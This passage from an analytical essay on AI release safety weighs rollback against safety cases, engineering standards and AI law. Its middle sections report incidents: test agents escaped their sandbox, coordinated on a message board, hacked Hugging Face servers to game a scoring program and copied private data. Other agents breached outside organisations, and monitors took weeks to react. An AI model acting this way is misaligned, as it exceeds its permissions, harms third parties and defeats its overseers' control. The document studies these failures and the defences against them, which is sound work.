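Harm can also fail to trigger an alarm when worrying messages are far apart. Forty-one expressions of suicidal thoughts in 18 months is about one every 13 days. A developer that acted only after seeing several in a week might never act. Showing a crisis line after each one would cost little, but having a person read all such conversations would cost more and intrude on users' privacy.

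Rolling back a faulty model does not correct what users came to believe while using it. ChatGPT's memory may also carry those beliefs over to the restored version and influence its answers. A developer could write to people who had asked the faulty version about their medication, as carmakers write to owners about a recall. But it would need to have kept records of who asked, and someone who has come to trust the chatbot over their doctor may not believe the letter.

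Even closing a dangerous user's account may not end their access to ChatGPT or stop their plans. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for planning gun violence, and the company closed it. Van Rootselaar opened another, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police but its public relations side overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this account.

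### Compensating actions

An agent can do lasting damage much faster than a chatbot, because it acts without first having to convince a person. Lonkar notes that a rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot undo some of the actions the agent has already taken in the outside world.

Engineers sometimes deal with this by pairing each step in a task with a compensating action that cancels its effect. Suppose an agent books a flight, pays for it and emails the itinerary to a client, and the trip turns out to be a mistake. The software works backwards by emailing a correction, requesting a refund and cancelling the booking.

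Reversing an agent's actions restores the original state only roughly. An airline may keep a fee when a booking is cancelled, and a client may have already read an email sent in error. Deleted files can be restored only if someone kept a backup. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but cannot recall documents that a thief has already copied. Reversal can also fail partway through. If each step of a ten-step task independently has a 95% chance of being reversed, the chance of reversing all ten is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

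Undoing an agent's actions also requires a record of what it did and permission to reverse it. If an agent breaks into another company's server, that company has to do the cleanup itself, because the developer would be committing another intrusion by sending the agent back.

Developers can prepare by making more actions reversible. They can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted files for a month and require a person's approval for payments. A monitor can then prevent the harm even if it takes a few minutes to raise an alert. These measures work only while the agent uses the tools it was given, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found other ways to act.

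### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online and set up a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Willison quotes the investigators' count of over 70,000 messages and files.

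The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the correct answers, but kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents later also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

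Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It had built that model only for internal research, so it had no customers to move to another model and no other companies' products to repair. These were close to ideal conditions for withdrawing a model, but the quarantine did not affect the data the agents had already copied.

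### An internal repair that failed

OpenAI had tried to fix the problem before the attack. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an agent got online on 26 May. A team inside the company saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who led the later security response did not know its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI restarted the tests after removing exposed credentials, blocking a known weakness and rebuilding the service, which also wiped the message board.

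By 8 July the agents were back online and had a new message board. Three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had detected a fault and restored service, but it had restarted the same kind of tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. The test still included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

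Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. They could therefore confirm much about the attack, but less about the missed warnings in May. OpenAI admits that it missed those warnings, which is some reason to believe its account of them.

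### Harm without a release

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In June, another internal agent at OpenAI had broken into the Medicare portal. In both cases the harm came from training or testing rather than from a public release, so neither a staged rollout nor a rollback protected the organisations that the agents attacked.

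In some ways, people outside OpenAI were less protected from its tests than its customers were from its products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. It had left those protections off to learn what the models could do before choosing safeguards for release.

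This case is a problem both for people who rely on rollback and for people who want confidence in a system's safety before release. Developers gain much of that confidence by testing dangerous abilities, and here the testing caused the harm. In October the state of Iowa included in its lawsuit a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

### Starting the method earlier

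Supporters of detect-and-revert can reply that developers should start it earlier, by treating an agent's first run inside the company as the first stage of the rollout. The developer would start with a few agents that have few permissions, watch them closely, and add agents or permissions only if nothing goes wrong.

Starting small may help even more with agents than with ordinary software. Suppose each agent in a test has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, and any agent that succeeds tells all the others. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

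1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

so on average about 840 agents escape. With 60 agents the chance is about 0.06, and on average 3.5 escape. Using a twentieth of the agents cuts the expected number of escapes by a factor of about 240, whereas Google's canary reduces failed requests only in proportion to its share of traffic. The disadvantage is that a test with 60 agents may never reveal what 1,200 would do together.

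OpenAI already worked this way in part. It limited staff access to its long-running model and monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. But its monitors of agents' written reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI's later replay suggests that improved monitors would have raised an alarm in time.

After the attack, OpenAI extended those monitors to all reinforcement learning and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also set clearer rules, which it had lacked in early July, for who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the risks of internal testing grow with a model's abilities. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its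 research systems.

These changes made detection much faster. In September, OpenAI's monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got round its internet restrictions, whereas in the summer it took 54 days from the first unintended internet access to the alert that led to an investigation. However, the changes did not stop the September agent from getting round its restrictions, and 15 minutes is long enough to send a message or delete a file. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

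Starting earlier therefore makes detect-and-revert more useful, but the developer still needs good reason to think the first agents cannot reach anyone outside. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment it used in July, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about.

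## Whether the ability to reverse counts as assurance

OpenAI was confident in the test environment its agents escaped from, but assurance requires good grounds for confidence. Engineering standards set out what counts as good grounds, and a developer that wants to rely on rollback can check its plan against those standards.

The final draft of the international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that specifies a property of the system, the limits on that property, the uncertainty, and the period and conditions in which the claim applies. "This update is safe" is too vague to qualify, but a developer could claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million of the model's answers to adults over the next month will contain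 dangerous medical advice.

British defence uses similar definitions. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own equipment projects, takes them from Defence Standard 00-056. It defines assurance as "adequate confidence and evidence, through due process, that safety requirements have been met", and requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. An older edition of the standard, the Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), defines a system as safe only if someone has demonstrated that its risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. By that definition, a chatbot that has never hurt anyone is not safe until someone has demonstrated this about its risks.

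### Whether confidence has to come before use

Neither definition of assurance contains the word "before". The international one allows claims about the future, so a developer can make claims about what its monitors and engineers will do after a release. But the developer needs grounds for those claims when it makes them. ISO/IEC/IEEE add that people generally need such grounds before they depend on a system, especially if it is complex, new, or uses a technology with a history of problems, such as software. The grounds should be stronger the more people depend on the system.

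A promise to gather evidence later does not meet this requirement. The standard calls a part of the case that is still to be written an "undeveloped argument". A promise to monitor an update and reverse it if anything goes wrong is an undeveloped argument until the developer can show how well it monitors and how quickly it can reverse the update.

The international standard's vocabulary excludes services that a company runs on an ongoing basis, so the developer of a hosted model such as ChatGPT might object that the standard doesn't apply. Other standards do cover services. The UK Ministry of Defence's current standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), applies to services such as access to a commercial satellite system, during trials as well as normal operation. Before the service starts, the contractor has to agree how it will manage safety.

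Under ASEMS guidance, a project should produce a safety case report before users trial the equipment, to show that the risks to them and to others are under control. It should produce another before the equipment enters service, and another whenever the design or the way people use it changes significantly. Under this approach, a trial can provide evidence for a wider release, but the project needs separate evidence that the trial itself is safe enough.

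The guidance does allow something like a canary. A project may pass a milestone with incomplete safety information if the person responsible restricts how people use the system. That person should consider how to tell users about the restrictions, how to enforce them, and whether they create new hazards. A canary restricts the number of users, which is easy to enforce. But its users often don't know they are in one, so they have no reason to take extra care.

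British practice is also less burdensome than critics of repeated safety cases might expect. One report can cover several minor variants of a system, with an appendix for each, and a case for low-risk equipment may be only a few pages long. Contractors who deliver a system in increments can analyse its hazards continuously, although every requirement still applies. An AI developer could therefore keep one safety case and add a page or two for a small update, as long as it showed that the update was small.

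### A safety case for detect-and-revert

The best way to defend detect-and-revert is to write it out as a safety case and see what that case requires. The international standard counts the people, procedures and facilities that operate a system as part of the system, so a developer can make its safety claim about the whole release process, including the monitors and the engineers on duty.

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and its developer wants to release an update that may have made the model's tone worse. The developer claims that the release will lead to at most 1,000 seriously bad decisions by users, and to no worse kind of harm. That claim depends on five others, shown here with invented figures.

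| Supporting claim | Example | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Early exposure is small | 1% of conversations for the first five days | Tests that the routing keeps to 1%, including on other companies' platforms |
| Monitors detect the harm in time | A 90% chance of detecting a harmful change of tone within five days | Trials in which the monitors grade answers from versions with known faults |
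| Reversal is quick | One day from detection to full reversal | Timed rehearsals with realistic traffic, and named staff with the authority to act |
| The fallback is safe | The old version meets fixed limits on flattery, dangerous advice and jailbreaks | Up-to-date tests of the old version, using current attacks and users' stored data |
| What remains afterwards is tolerable | Few lasting effects and no new dangerous abilities | An analysis of possible hazards, and tests of what the new version can do |

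The developer needs all of this evidence before release, because it relies on these claims as soon as the first user is exposed. It can get much of the evidence without exposing anyone. For example, OpenAI could have its monitors grade a mix of answers from the GPT-4o version it withdrew in April 2025 and answers from a better version. Monitors that cannot tell the two apart would probably miss a similar fault in a live release. Passing this test would show little about whether the monitors would catch unfamiliar faults.

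The claims about exposure, detection and reversal mostly concern the release process, so much of the evidence for them carries over from one update to the next. This helps a company that updates its models every few weeks. It could test its monitors and practice rolling back on a regular schedule, and spend the limited time before each release examining what the update changed.

The ability to roll back a release cannot replace all assurance about the models themselves. A rollback is safe only if the earlier model is safe. If the developer justified that model only by its ability to return to a still earlier one, it has to justify the earlier one too. The chain can end only with a version that somebody assessed in another way, or with switching the service off, which may harm customers who depend on it. The developer also needs to know what harm the new model could do that a rollback would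 not undo. For example, if the model gives someone a method for making a weapon, that person still has the method after the rollback.

All five claims also have to hold together. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument sound only if the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. If the developer is 95% sure of each claim, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

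or 77% sure of all five. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, it has to be about 99% sure of each part.

ASEMS guidance generally gives more weight to direct evidence about a product than to appeals to the process that produced it. This suggests that timed results from a rollback rehearsal are worth more than a well-written rollback procedure. The guidance also requires a manager who rejects independent advice, such as the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, to justify the decision with clear evidence.

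### How much harm a rollback prevents

A simple formula puts the five claims together. If r is the rate of harm per conversation, v is the number of exposed conversations a day, D is the number of days until detection and R is the number of days that reversal takes, the total harm is

H = r × v × (D + R) + C,

where C is the harm that continues after the reversal. Staging reduces v, monitoring reduces D and a well-prepared rollback reduces R. C depends on what the model did while it was in use. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

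**A fault of tone.** Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 leads to a seriously bad decision. With 1% of traffic, five days to detection and one day to reverse, the update causes

0.0001 × 1,000,000 × (5 + 1) = 600

bad decisions. If a tenth of these people later make another bad decision because they still believe what the chatbot told them, C is 60 and the total is 660, within the developer's limit of 1,000. Reversing in an hour instead of a day would reduce the total to about 550. Detecting the fault in two days instead of five would halve it to 330.

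But the developer claimed only a 90% chance of detecting the fault during the canary. Suppose that in the other 10% of cases the update goes to everyone and stays in use for 60 days. It then causes 600,000 bad decisions, plus 60,000 afterwards. The expected total is

0.9 × 660 + 0.1 × 660,000 ≈ 67,000,

and over 99% of it comes from the possibility that the monitors miss the fault. Raising the chance of detection to 99% would cut the expected total to about 7,300. An instant rollback would barely change it. A developer in this position should therefore spend its next month improving its monitors, even if its engineers would find it easier to speed up the rollback.

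**A leaked dangerous method.** Now suppose that one conversation in ten million reveals a working method for an attack to somebody who posts it online. The developer notices the weakness and withdraws the update two days after releasing it to 1% of traffic. The expected number of leaks is

0.0000001 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 0.2,

which means about an 18% chance of at least one. If a posted method leads to 100 attacks over the following years, whatever the developer does next, the expected harm is 18 attacks. All of them happen after the reversal.

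Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, finds that they are dangerous and takes down the download page the next day. People who already have copies use them for one extra attack every 100 days on average, until the model becomes obsolete after three years. The copies therefore cause 0.01 extra attacks before the page comes down and about 11 afterwards.

| Case | Harm before withdrawal | Harm after withdrawal | Share after withdrawal |
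|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of tone, detected in the canary | 600 bad decisions | 60 bad decisions | 9% |
| Leaked method, during the canary | None | 18 attacks | 100% |
| Published weights | 0.01 attacks | 11 attacks | 99.9% |

Different assumptions would change these figures, but rollback will do little when the harm can continue without the model. For a leaked method or published weights, the developer has to argue before release that C will be small. That means finding out what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, which is the kind of assessment that detect-and-revert was meant to replace.

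### Controlling risk and justifying confidence

Critics can object that even a well-written version of this case describes risk control, not assurance. A sprinkler system limits fire damage but gives a building's owner no reason to think the wiring is sound.

Some research on AI risk also distinguishes measures that reduce risk from assurance. Stelling and colleagues class monitoring how people use a model as a deployment measure, alongside filters and other safeguards against misuse. They reserve "assurance processes" for work that provides affirmative evidence of safety when such measures are not enough, such as a safety case. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level, and they list assurance among the things it supports.

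The ability to reverse a release is a way to control risk, and evidence about that ability can be part of assurance. If two developers have equally fast rollback systems, but one has tested its system many times and the other has never tried it, the systems would limit harm equally well, but only the first developer has grounds for confidence in its system. Such evidence supports a claim about how much harm a release will do, but not the claim that the model is safe.

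Supporters can also reply that aviation and medicine rely on monitoring in service. Both need it because trials are too small to find rare problems. By the rule of three, a drug that causes no serious reactions in 3,000 volunteers could still cause one in every 1,000 patients. Feakins and colleagues call continued evaluation after release one of the most basic principles of safety engineering.

These industries, however, generally monitor products that have already been approved. Denney and Pai define dynamic assurance, their method for aircraft, as continued and justified confidence that the risk matches an approved baseline. Engineers need that baseline before they can check whether the risk has drifted from it. Since at least 2007, the UK Ministry of Defence has required contractors to record data from a system's use and compare them with the safety case. If the data refute the case, the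 contractor must act to keep the system safe, which under current guidance can mean taking it out of service. Monitoring is most valuable here as an attempt to prove the safety case wrong, so the safety case has to exist first.

Aviation and medicine are also imperfect models for the most serious risks of AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. If an AI system could do irreversible harm on a global scale, there might be no chance to learn from the first accident. Most chatbot updates carry no such risk, so for them the comparison with aviation and medicine supports a modest assessment before release followed by careful monitoring.

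### What the law requires before and after an update

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have had to decide how much a developer must do before releasing a new model, and how much of that it must repeat for an update. Their rules focus on the most capable models and the most severe risks.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code, published in July 2025, also requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. In a Model Report, which is close to a safety case, the developer has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable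 conditions would invalidate that explanation.

Under the Code, if a planned change would materially undermine that explanation, the developer must repeat the full assessment and revise the report before releasing the change. Examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer, if they materially change the model's abilities or behaviour. A smaller change does not require a new full assessment, but the developer must decide that it is small before releasing it. The developer must also monitor the model after release and, for its most capable models, normally update the report at least every six months.

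The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines, but the law doesn't empower it to order a developer to withdraw a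 model. The federal government used export controls when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new model | Full risk assessment and Model Report, under the Code | Published framework, and a report by the day of release | Similar to California |
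| Before an update | Full assessment again if the change materially undermines the earlier justification | New report if the developer judges the change substantial | Similar to California |
| After release | Monitoring, incident reports and regular updates to the Model Report | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Withdrawal | The Commission can request it and fine a developer that refuses | No specific power | No specific power |

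None of these laws explicitly allows a developer to monitor a model after release instead of assessing it beforehand. The European Code comes closest to ruling this out, because a developer must finish a new assessment before releasing any change that would undermine the earlier one. California's law is more permissive because it doesn't set a standard for how thorough the assessment must be. A developer could therefore write a framework that relies heavily on monitoring for all but its largest updates, and would then be in breach only if it failed to follow that framework.

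The laws also leave out many of the faults that developers most often use rollback to fix. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Bad personal advice given separately to millions of people would not normally meet that definition. The European Code covers harmful manipulation, but it is doubtful that this includes a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery. If OpenAI released an update like its April 2025 one in California today, it might have to publish a short report, but SB 53 would not require it to test for sycophancy first.
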